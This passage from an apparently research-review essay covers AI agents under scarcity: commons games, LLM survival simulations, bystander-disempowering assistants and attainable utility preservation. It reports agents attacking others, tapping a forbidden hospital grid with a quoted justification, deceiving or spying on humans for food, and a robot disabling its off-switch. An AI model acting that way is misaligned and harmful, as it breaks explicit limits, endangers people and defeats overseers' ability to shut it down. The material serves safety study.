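Willis and colleagues found an even clearer case of this in a game where five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. Over a whole game, eating green is better even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent gets a share each time anyone eats one of the new green ones. Agents that started in a full group ate almost nothing but red. Their interests hardly conflicted, but they earned little because they failed to learn that green was better. Agents did learn this when they started in smaller groups, where each agent's share of a green mushroom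 is larger.

### Agents that learn to barter

The agents so far have all wanted the same thing, but *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) studies agents with different tastes and skills. In its game, Fruit Market, five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers share a map of fruit trees. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe tree picks apples immediately but has only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. Any agent can post an offer, such as one apple for one banana, and the game automatically swaps the goods when two nearby agents make compatible offers.

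An Apple Farmer and a Banana Farmer each get a reward of 1 if they eat one of their own fruit, or 8 if they swap first. Prices can range from three apples for one banana to three bananas for one apple. Even at the worst price for the Apple Farmer, it trades three apples, worth 3 to it in total, for a banana worth 8, while the Banana Farmer trades a banana worth 1 for apples worth 24. At every available price, both get more from trading than from eating the fruit they give up, and their interests conflict only over the price.

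The agents learned to specialise, trade and eat mostly the fruit they preferred. When Johanson and colleagues doubled the number of apple trees, apples became cheaper. The Banana Farmers, who like to eat apples, gained the most.

Trade depended on two details of the environment as well as on being profitable. The first was hunger. An agent that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 per step until it eats. When Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty, the agents hardly traded, and the group earned much less. Hunger had given the agents a reason to carry spare fruit, which they needed to discover trade. Without hunger, they slowly picked the fruit they liked best and ate it almost immediately. When Johanson and colleagues also made it impossible for agents to pick the other kind of fruit, trade emerged without hunger, but later.

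The second detail was the automatic swap. In a version without it, agents could only drop fruit or hand it to a neighbour, and they soon stopped doing either. An agent that gives away fruit loses out unless the other agent gives something back, and the other agent could eat the gift and give nothing. Johanson and colleagues compare the automatic swap to the customs and institutions, such as private property, that make exchange safe among people. Fruit Market has no beam and no way to steal, so it shows that selfish agents can learn to trade when force is impossible, but not that they would choose to trade if they could use force.

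### Local prices, and who loses when borders open

Johanson and colleagues also built a map with an apple-rich region, a mixed region in the middle and a banana-rich region. They compared three versions of the borders between them:

| Border | Typical price in the apple-rich region | Typical price in the banana-rich region |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 1 apple for 1 banana | 1 apple for 1 banana |
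| Thin walls that agents can trade across | about 3 apples for 2 bananas | about 2 apples for 3 bananas |
| Thick walls that block trade | 3 apples for 1 banana | 1 apple for 3 bananas |

Agents learned these prices without being programmed to set them, asking for more where their fruit was rare and accepting less where it was common. When the walls were thin and Johanson and colleagues cut the number of trees in the middle to a quarter, five of the eight agents trained for that region began to profit from the price difference by buying fruit on one side and selling it on the other. They earned more than agents with the same skills who only farmed.

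Opening the borders raised the group's total reward but left some agents worse off. Behind thick walls, the Banana Farmers in the apple-rich region could charge a high price because bananas were rare there. Once agents could trade across the border, these farmers faced competition and earned less. People with a scarce skill could lose in the same way if an AI began to offer that skill cheaply, even if the AI took nothing from them by force and total wealth went up.

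### Equal agents, and no people

Most of these agents had the same abilities and learned by the same method, so they could harm each other about equally. Researchers have mostly introduced modest differences between agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) includes a version of Harvest in which five of ten agents have a wider beam, and another in which apples are worth three times as much to half the agents as to the rest. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), two of four agents start closer to the apples. Those two collected more when all four learned to maximise the group's total, but a learning rule with a fairness correction brought the four to similar rewards. None of these advantages is comparable to that of an AI that can out-think people and doesn't need them.

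Experiments that include people have tested a different relationship between human and AI goals. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to distribute a shared resource among players, who could keep what they received or give some back with interest. The AI learned with simulated players modelled on humans and was meant to promote sustainable contributions from real ones. Its objective was the players' total return, so it had no goal of its own that could conflict with theirs.

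People can also protect a commons in ways that most of these agents cannot. Perolat and colleagues point out that human communities bargain, build consensus and appeal to local officials, while the agents in their study can only move, harvest and tag. Agents built from language models can at least talk to each other, so they can make agreements before the stock runs out.

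## Language models under scarcity

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers turn it into an agent by describing a situation in words, asking for the next action and having a program carry it out. Unlike the agents that learned to harvest apples by trial and error, which started with no knowledge and a fixed reward, a language model has already been trained on many human accounts of overfishing, famine and theft. Its goal is whatever its training and prompt together lead it to pursue.

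### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing after that. Two other versions, with a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

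Most of the 15 models nearly always emptied the lake within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. The failures looked more like poor foresight than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22%. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount kept the resource going four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues meant this as a test of moral reasoning, based on the question "What if everybody does that?" But the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it.

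*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, 2025) repeated the main experiments and found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the reminder. In mixed groups, strong models led weaker ones to behave more like them.

Newer models often do well when all agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of 120 dollars. What remains after each round doubles, up to a limit of 120 dollars. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking 3 more dollars therefore earns an agent 1 dollar and costs it only 0.75 dollars in that round, but it leaves less to grow. In a second version, one agent, the king, moves last and may take everything that remains.

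| Model | Runs sustained, equal agents | Runs sustained, with a king | Group payoff, equal agents | Group payoff, with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 1,052 | 953 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 925 | 185 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 929 | 551 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 920 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 1,032 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 611 | 54 |

The king's power usually hurt the king too. A GPT-5 agent earned about 231 among equals, while a whole group with a king earned 185, so the king would have been worse off even with all of it. For GPT-5, the harm seems to have come from the king's right to take without limit, because its groups sustained the pool in every run when the last mover had the same limit as everyone else.

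### When the resource can't meet demand

Current models also start to overuse a resource when it becomes scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in groups of four copies of the same model. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run and could draw on a shared reserve at night, but the agents couldn't communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve, and the main test varied only how fast the reserve refilled.

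All three models preserved the reserve when the most it could regain was 11 units a round or more, and overdrew it when the most it could regain was 10 or 9.17. At 9.17, the reserve averaged between 39% and 58% below the level at which it refills fastest. The group could have kept the reserve roughly steady at that level by giving up less than 2 of the 40 units it used each night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish players would do. As in the fishing example, patient players would preserve the reserve if their discount factor was 0.95, but at 0.90 they would run it down about as badly as the models did. The models had instructions to look after their own future supply but failed at that too.

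Restraint could still protect everyone in these cases, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adapts GovSim so that sometimes it can't. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, or 35 in total, and an agent that can't cover its needs from its catch or savings drops out permanently. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units, enough for four agents.

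Rehm let some groups write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, redistribute fish or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs in each condition. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any member starving.

| What the lake can supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
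| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough over the whole run | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Laws made almost no difference once fish were scarce. Agents often proposed laws to remove someone but rarely passed them.

In the harshest version, letting the models reason at length before acting raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40, and all 11 successes involved removing members. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised success by the same amount, but all five members survived in ten of its 11 successes. Although the lake was the same, the 100 units were enough to cover the shortfall that otherwise forced someone out.

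### Two agents with no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment that placed agents on a grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Every move used energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could collect food, reproduce, give energy away, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared a lot and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared very little.

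In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still uses one unit per step, so both can last about 20 steps, or one can kill the other and last about 40. Either way, the pair gets about 40 steps of life in total. If each agent cares only about how long it lasts, this is close to a constant-sum game. But the agents could see only nearby cells, so they didn't know there was no food, and many pairs searched for it together until both died.

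| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy, without the game sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations fit six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one when the prompt called the situation a game. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. A model that never attacked in six trials might still attack up to 46% of the time. The evidence for restraint is somewhat better for the two Claude models, which never attacked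 in a combined 24 trials across both prompts.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct, but another of their tests makes this doubtful. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that entering the zone would soon kill them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that shared most, obeyed in only a third of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, obeyed every time. A survival instinct should have influenced each model the same way in both tests.

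### A shared battery and a hospital's electricity

The agents in those experiments could harm only each other. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested what happens when agents can meet their own needs by harming people. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model try to last 13 turns. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently if it runs out. It needs 12.5 units to last to the end.

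An agent can draw between 0.5 and 5 units a turn from a shared battery, which doesn't refill. It can also receive power from another agent if both are at a discussion table, or tap the city grid, which gives 10 units each time and never runs out. Moving between the battery, the table and the grid takes a turn. Each agent is told in its prompt that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that using it "directly harms humans" and is forbidden. But it is also told that its "primary goal is to survive".

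Mohammadi and Yavari varied how much power the agents had at the start:

| Level | Each agent starts with | Shared battery | What the group needs to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 30 | Nothing more |
| Medium | 15 | 15 | Nothing more |
| Low | 10 | 10 | 2.5 units each from the battery |

At the low level, the agents have 40 units between them and the battery has 10, exactly the 50 they need. The agents don't have to choose between their own survival and people's electricity at any level. A conflict arises only if some agents take more than their share of the battery and don't give any back.

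Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times at each level, for 330 runs. The other 240 of their 570 runs tested modified agents. The table shows results for eight of the models. Tap counts are totals for all four agents in a run.

| Model | Taps, high level | Taps, low level | Agents surviving, low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
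| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

Mohammadi and Yavari describe three types of behaviour. Ethical models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never tap the grid. Exploitative models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, tap it heavily at every level of power supply. Context-dependent models tap it more when power is short. The last two types overlap, since Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid about 20 times a run when power was plentiful and about 60% more often when it was scarce.

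Scarcity made the worst models worse, but it doesn't explain most of what they took. At the high level, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents took about 247 units from the grid per run, though they needed none. At the low level, they tapped the grid 36 times, though one tap each would have kept all four agents running even without the battery.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku agents left the grid alone, but fewer than half of them survived at the low level, even though the group used up the whole battery. They must have divided it unevenly, and those with power to spare never gave any to the others. Eight of the 11 models made no transfers at all at the low level, and GPT-4o-mini, which made the most, averaged 1.6 per run. The design may have discouraged transfers, since both agents had to use turns getting to the table and the prompt warned them against talking too much. Still, the Claude agents could all have survived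 without harming people if they had shared the battery's power.

In another set of runs, an agent that tapped the grid was told that it felt guilty and wanted to make up for its mistake, and one that cooperated got a similar message about satisfaction. At the low level, these messages cut taps from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Every agent still survived, so most of the earlier harm had been unnecessary for survival in practice as well as in theory.

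Mohammadi and Yavari argue that these messages work far better than giving the same moral instructions in the initial prompt. This was true for Qwen 2.5 72B, which still tapped the grid 20.8 times with instructions alone. But Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it 8.5 times with instructions alone, so for that model they worked about as well as the messages.

The people in DECIDE-SIM exist only as a sentence in the prompt. They can't object, cut off the supply or offer the agents a deal, and the simulation doesn't measure how much each tap hurts them. *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation with two human characters, whose actions GPT-4o chose. They and a robot each started with 15 units of food, which they could eat, give away or take from each other.

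In tests by Chen and colleagues, a robot run by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 ethical violations per run, such as deceiving a human or spying on one to get extra food. GPT-4o robots committed none. But the researchers ran each model only three times. They describe the situation as zero-sum, but the robots had a more basic problem than competition, because they died after one to three days on average with more than half of their food uneaten.

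### What one sentence can change

Rehm's experiment gives much stronger evidence that wording matters. Besides running the fishery, Rehm asked models to vote on a fixed law that would remove one named agent. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Each figure comes from 80 ballots, so chance can't explain such a large difference.

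The agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they saw, so a reported concern does little to predict how a model will vote.

Support for a law also depended on how its victim was presented. In another test, Rehm took a law from one of the fishery runs and changed when it would remove someone. It passed on 8% of ballots when a preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and on 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no victim. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't missed it.

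Prompt wording can also encourage cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents in two economic games tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and presented the game as non-zero-sum. Whether agents treat a situation as zero-sum may therefore depend partly on how it is described to them.

### Does role-play predict conduct?

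No real hospital lost power in these experiments, and the models may have treated them as fiction. A familiar science-fiction plot has an AI that must survive near a forbidden source of electricity, and a program that learned to continue text might continue that plot. In one log, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent called tapping the grid "ethically questionable, but survival is my primary goal", and the second half of that quotation comes almost word for word from its instructions.

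GPT-4o attacked less when told it was in a game, even though the rules about energy and death were the same. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks when it wasn't told this may reflect a real survival instinct. But if a drive to survive had caused those attacks, one sentence about a game shouldn't have removed most of them.

Asking models what they would do isn't a reliable alternative. In a quiz, GPT-4o-mini always chose to take a sustainable amount from Borah's pool, yet its groups destroyed the pool within about one round when there was a king. All six models in the quiz recognised at least 92% of the time that restraint would earn more over several rounds, but many of them didn't follow that strategy.

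*The Energy Society* (2026) tries to make the stakes more real by deducting from an agent's budget whenever it generates text. An agent that uses up its budget stops running, although this ends only its part in the simulation. Smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when resources were short. In a competitive version, agents sometimes gave others self-serving advice.

These results are still relevant to real systems, because a language model that manages an actual electricity grid also receives descriptions in text and sends back commands. If it mistakes a real emergency for a game, the damage is still real. A model that recognises a test may also behave better there than it would at work. These simulations can therefore show what a model might do, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do it.

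Differences between models are easier to interpret because each experiment gave all its models the same rules. In DECIDE-SIM, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never tapped the grid, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the same company, tapped it 36 times a run under scarcity. The environment allowed both behaviours but didn't determine which one occurred.

We also can't sort models into safe and dangerous ones with a single test. GPT-4o preserved Borah's pool even when it played a king who could take everything, and it committed no violations in *Survival Games*. But it apparently killed its neighbour in five of six trials when there was no food. To find out whether an AI would take electricity from a hospital, developers would have to test that model with the instructions and powers it will have.

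## An assistant that helps one person at another's expense

An AI can create conflict between people without pursuing any goal of its own. Suppose a household robot clears a path for an elderly man by pushing a chair into the doorway of his daughter's room. The robot isn't trying to harm her, but she has lost a way out. Yang, Cakmak, Zhang and Kleiman-Weiner study this kind of harm in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). They built a set of gridworlds, Disempower-Grid, in which an assistant serves one human, the user, and ignores another, the bystander.

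Each human gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, and neither's reward depends on the other's. The setup therefore lacks the random goals that produced conflict in Harris and Suo's grids, where each agent cared about the other's position. The humans can still get in each other's way, and the assistant can move the boxes between them and the rest of the room.

### Measuring the bystander's options

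Yang and colleagues measure each person's options by empowerment. To estimate it, they simulate each action the person could take next, let everyone move at random for a few steps, and record where the person ends up. If P<sub>a</sub>(x) is the probability of ending in cell x after first taking action a, and P(x) is the average of this over all the actions in the set A, then

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{x}P_a(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_a(x)}{P(x)}$$

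The result is high if the person's choice of action strongly affects where they end up. It simplifies empowerment by giving every action equal weight, instead of using the most informative mix of actions, and by counting only the person's own position.

In this example, a person can stand still or try to step in one of four directions, and we consider only the next move. If the person tries to step into a wall or a box, they stay in place.

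| Open neighbouring cells | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0 |

Let J<sub>B</sub>(π) be the bystander's expected total empowerment over time, with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy π. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if J<sub>B</sub> is lower under its policy than under a random one. A disempowered bystander has fewer options, but may still reach the goal just as often if the lost options were of no use to it.

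### Trading one person's options for another's

Yang and colleagues prove that disempowerment arises when an assistant systematically picks actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. For each state s, let H(s) be the set of such trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment by at least δ<sub>U</sub> and lower the bystander's by at least δ<sub>B</sub>. The theorem depends on how much more often the trained assistant, π<sub>A</sub>, takes these actions than a reference assistant, π<sub>ref</sub>, would in the same states:

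$$\eta=\sum_s d_{\pi_A}(s)\,\bigl[\pi_A(H(s)\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(H(s)\mid s)\bigr]_+$$

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s when the trained assistant is acting, and the bracket with a plus sign is zero when the difference is negative. If a state has a discounted count of 4, and the trained assistant takes a trade-off action there 70% of the time while the random one would do so 20% of the time, that state adds 4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 2 to η.

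In simplified form, the argument splits the bystander's change in empowerment into two parts. Suppose each extra trade-off action costs the bystander at least δ<sub>B</sub> in total, and everything else the assistant does differently gives back at most C. Then

$$J_B(\pi_A)-J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;-\delta_B\,\eta+C$$

The bystander must lose if δ<sub>B</sub>η is larger than C. With η = 2 and δ<sub>B</sub> = 0.5, the bystander loses at least 1 bit minus whatever the assistant gives back.

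The theorem assumes most of what one would like to know, namely that trade-off actions exist, that the assistant favours them, and that its other actions don't make up for the damage. The user's gain, δ<sub>U</sub>, doesn't appear in the inequality and only helps explain why an assistant that serves the user would pick such actions. The theorem gives a way to account for the harm, but one has to run the assistant to find out how often it happens.

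### How the bystander loses options

In one of the hand-designed rooms, the user starts trapped in a corner beside a narrow hallway. The assistant frees the user and pushes a box to the right, trapping the bystander. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant would have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box.

An assistant with a body can also block a hallway by standing in it. Yang and colleagues found that an assistant without a body, which could slide boxes from anywhere in the room, disempowered the bystander too. In another room, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this more often during training, although its only objective was the user's empowerment.

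The assistant can also do harm by omission. After pushing the box into the hallway, it never pulls the box back, because its objective gives it no reason to. A bystander can even count as disempowered when the assistant has touched nothing nearby. Suppose a box leaves the bystander with one open neighbouring cell, worth 0.72 bits. A randomly acting assistant would have knocked the box away early in 30% of runs, leaving four open cells and raising the bystander's average to about 1.2 bits. An assistant that attends only to the user leaves the bystander at 0.72 bits, which is almost half a bit less than with the random assistant but the same as with an idle one.

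People would probably judge these cases differently. The daughter whose door the robot blocked has a complaint that she wouldn't have if the robot had only failed to tidy her room. A random baseline counts both cases together. The choice of baseline matters less in the hallway room, because an idle assistant would not have pushed the box there either.

### Four hundred small rooms

To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on 5×5 grids and tested assistants with four levels of capability:

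- An assistant with a body that can push boxes next to it.
- An assistant with a body that can push and pull them.
- An assistant without a body that can move any box in the room.
- The same assistant with the added power to freeze the bystander.

They also compared two objectives, empowerment and goal inference. An assistant that maximises empowerment tries to keep as many positions as possible within the user's reach, without knowing where the user wants to go. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related objective to language models that help a person write code. An assistant that uses goal inference tries to make it likely that the user reaches the goal. In their experiments this assistant can see the user's goal, so the results show what happens when the inference has succeeded.

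The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment ranged from 27% to 96%. Both extremes came from the assistant that could freeze people, with 96% under goal inference and 27% under empowerment maximisation. These rates are for the bystander, although the results table is labelled "user" in its caption.

The difference probably arises because an assistant that knows the user's goal needs only one clear route. Once that route is open, freezing the bystander doesn't hinder the user and keeps the bystander from blocking the way. An assistant that maximises empowerment has reason to keep the whole area around the user open, and a frozen bystander is still an obstacle. Moving boxes is often more useful, since it can open up space for both people. Freezing can still increase the user's empowerment, as it did in the hand-designed room, but apparently not in most layouts.

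The layouts were the same under both objectives, so in at least 69% of them the freezing assistant disempowered the bystander when it pursued the user's goal but not when it pursued the user's empowerment. The walls and boxes can't explain that difference, and neither can a conflict between what the two humans want, since their rewards are independent in every layout. Giving the assistant the user's exact goal made it more dangerous to the bystander here, because it could then identify which of the bystander's options the user didn't need.

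Less capable assistants weren't reliably safer either. In the hand-designed rooms, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, yet it disempowered the bystander about as much. It could still block the hallway, but it couldn't pull a box away to reopen it.

The rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary building. The program that generated the layouts looked for a starting cell where the user could be trapped, put boxes next to it, and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. It threw out any layout in which the bystander couldn't reach the goal. The assistant therefore has a problem to fix, and the bystander starts with a route to the goal that could be blocked. One box can also close off much of a 5×5 grid, while in a larger space people could more often walk around it.

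The humans in these rooms are also easy to harm. Both follow a fixed program that finds the shortest open path to the goal. They will take a detour around a box, but they don't anticipate the assistant, complain to it or ask each other for help. A real user who saw the bystander stuck behind a box would often tell the assistant to move it.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

In an earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) reported extensions of empowerment that would let an assistant empower one person without harming another. They had caregiving in mind, where a patient's assistant shares the home with relatives and carers. The full paper tests the most obvious extension, having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment.

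Yang and colleagues tested the remedy in the hallway room rather than in the 400 random layouts. They kept the room's walls, boxes and starting positions, and made 110 versions by moving the goal and a key that a person must pick up first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. They tested the remedy on the 106 affected versions. Leaving out four makes little difference, but all 106 are variations on a single room.

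The joint objective mostly stopped the harm to the bystander but rarely increased the bystander's empowerment by much. Empowerment rose in 52% of the affected layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. (An appendix to an earlier version lists 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, so the two percentages may be swapped.) Where empowerment rose, it ended about 2% above its level with a random assistant. Elsewhere it ended 0.6% below that level, a difference that could be due to chance.

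Under the joint objective, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant devoted to the user alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. Yang and colleagues had expected the joint objective to fail to protect the bystander. It succeeded, but they then asked whether an assistant that gives up this much of the user's benefit is still doing its job.

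This might look like proof that one person's gain has to be the other's loss, but it isn't. In the original version of the room, both people had more empowerment and more reward with the joint objective than with a random assistant. An invented example, in bits of empowerment, shows how that fits with a cost to the user:

| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
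| Frees the user and blocks the hallway | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Frees the user by moving aside | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Divides its effort between the two | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

An assistant that maximises only the user's empowerment has no reason to prefer the second or third row, so accidents of training determine whether the bystander gets 0.7 or 1.6. An assistant that maximises the sum picks the last row, where the user gets 0.3 less. One that put the user first and used the bystander's empowerment only to break ties would pick the third row, where the user gets as much as in the second and both people do better than with random behaviour.

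Breaking ties is enough only when the harm gains the user nothing, as in the hallway. An assistant that only breaks ties would still shut the bystander in if that gained the user a hundredth of a bit. To prevent this, designers would have to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up. Adding the two scores is one option, but it becomes harder with more bystanders because the assistant must know what each of them can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a fairer way of combining power across many people.

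### Bystanders of real assistants

Nobody seems to have measured this kind of loss among people who live or work around real AI assistants. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants that were built around one user and came to involve other people. They found 118 distinct risks and sorted them into five groups: confusion over who is speaking, leaks of private information, failures to coordinate a group, confusion over who has authority, and social disruption. None of these groups is specifically about a bystander's loss of options.

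Some of the risks come close to being zero-sum. An assistant that gathers information for one employee can burden colleagues with requests, and a scheduling agent can commit to a plan before it checks whether everyone affected is free. But people who never use the assistant get less attention in this research. Of the 123 roles the review recorded for other people, 100 belonged to those who dealt with an assistant directly. The review found countermeasures that had been built or tested for only 32 of the 118 risks.

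*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, but mainly for harm to the user. It found that severe cases were a small share, and that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. It leaves to future work how people may disempower others through an AI. User ratings would be an even worse measure of that harm, because the people affected don't rate the conversation. If an assistant books the only large meeting room for its user every afternoon, the user will be satisfied, and the harm to the rest of the office will show up only if somebody also records when they could have used the room.

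## Objectives that protect people's options

An assistant that serves only its user has no reason to keep a bystander's doorway clear, and an AI with a fixed budget depletes whatever its goal leaves out. Designers would be sure to forget something if they tried to list everything else that people value, so some researchers have looked for one general term to add to an AI's objective that lowers its reward when it closes off possibilities. The term can measure what the AI could still do, which is fairly easy to calculate, or what people could still do, which is closer to what matters.

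### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) begin *Conservative Agency* with a factory robot whose goal is slightly wrong. Its designers can correct the goal once they notice the mistake, but correcting it helps little if the robot has already wrecked the machines. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has given it that goal.

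Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these attainable utilities compared with doing nothing:

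$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Dividing by the total for doing nothing turns the penalty into a fraction, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for crossing a room. It can push a crate into a corner and never be able to pull it out, or take slightly longer and walk around the crate. Each route counts as one action, and λ is 0.67.

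| | Do nothing | Shove the crate | Walk around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility for "crate by the door" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility for "crate by the window" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Attainable utility for "robot by the window" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

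The robot walks around the crate, although nobody told it that the crate mattered. In a gridworld with a similar crate, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behavior. Turner and colleagues think this works because attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a wedged crate is bad for every goal that involves moving it.

The penalty counts gains in the robot's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If designers are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve anything, while disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve almost every goal. A penalty only on losses would not discourage the robot from disabling the switch.

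Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five small gridworlds. To pass, an agent had to avoid wedging a crate, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
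| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
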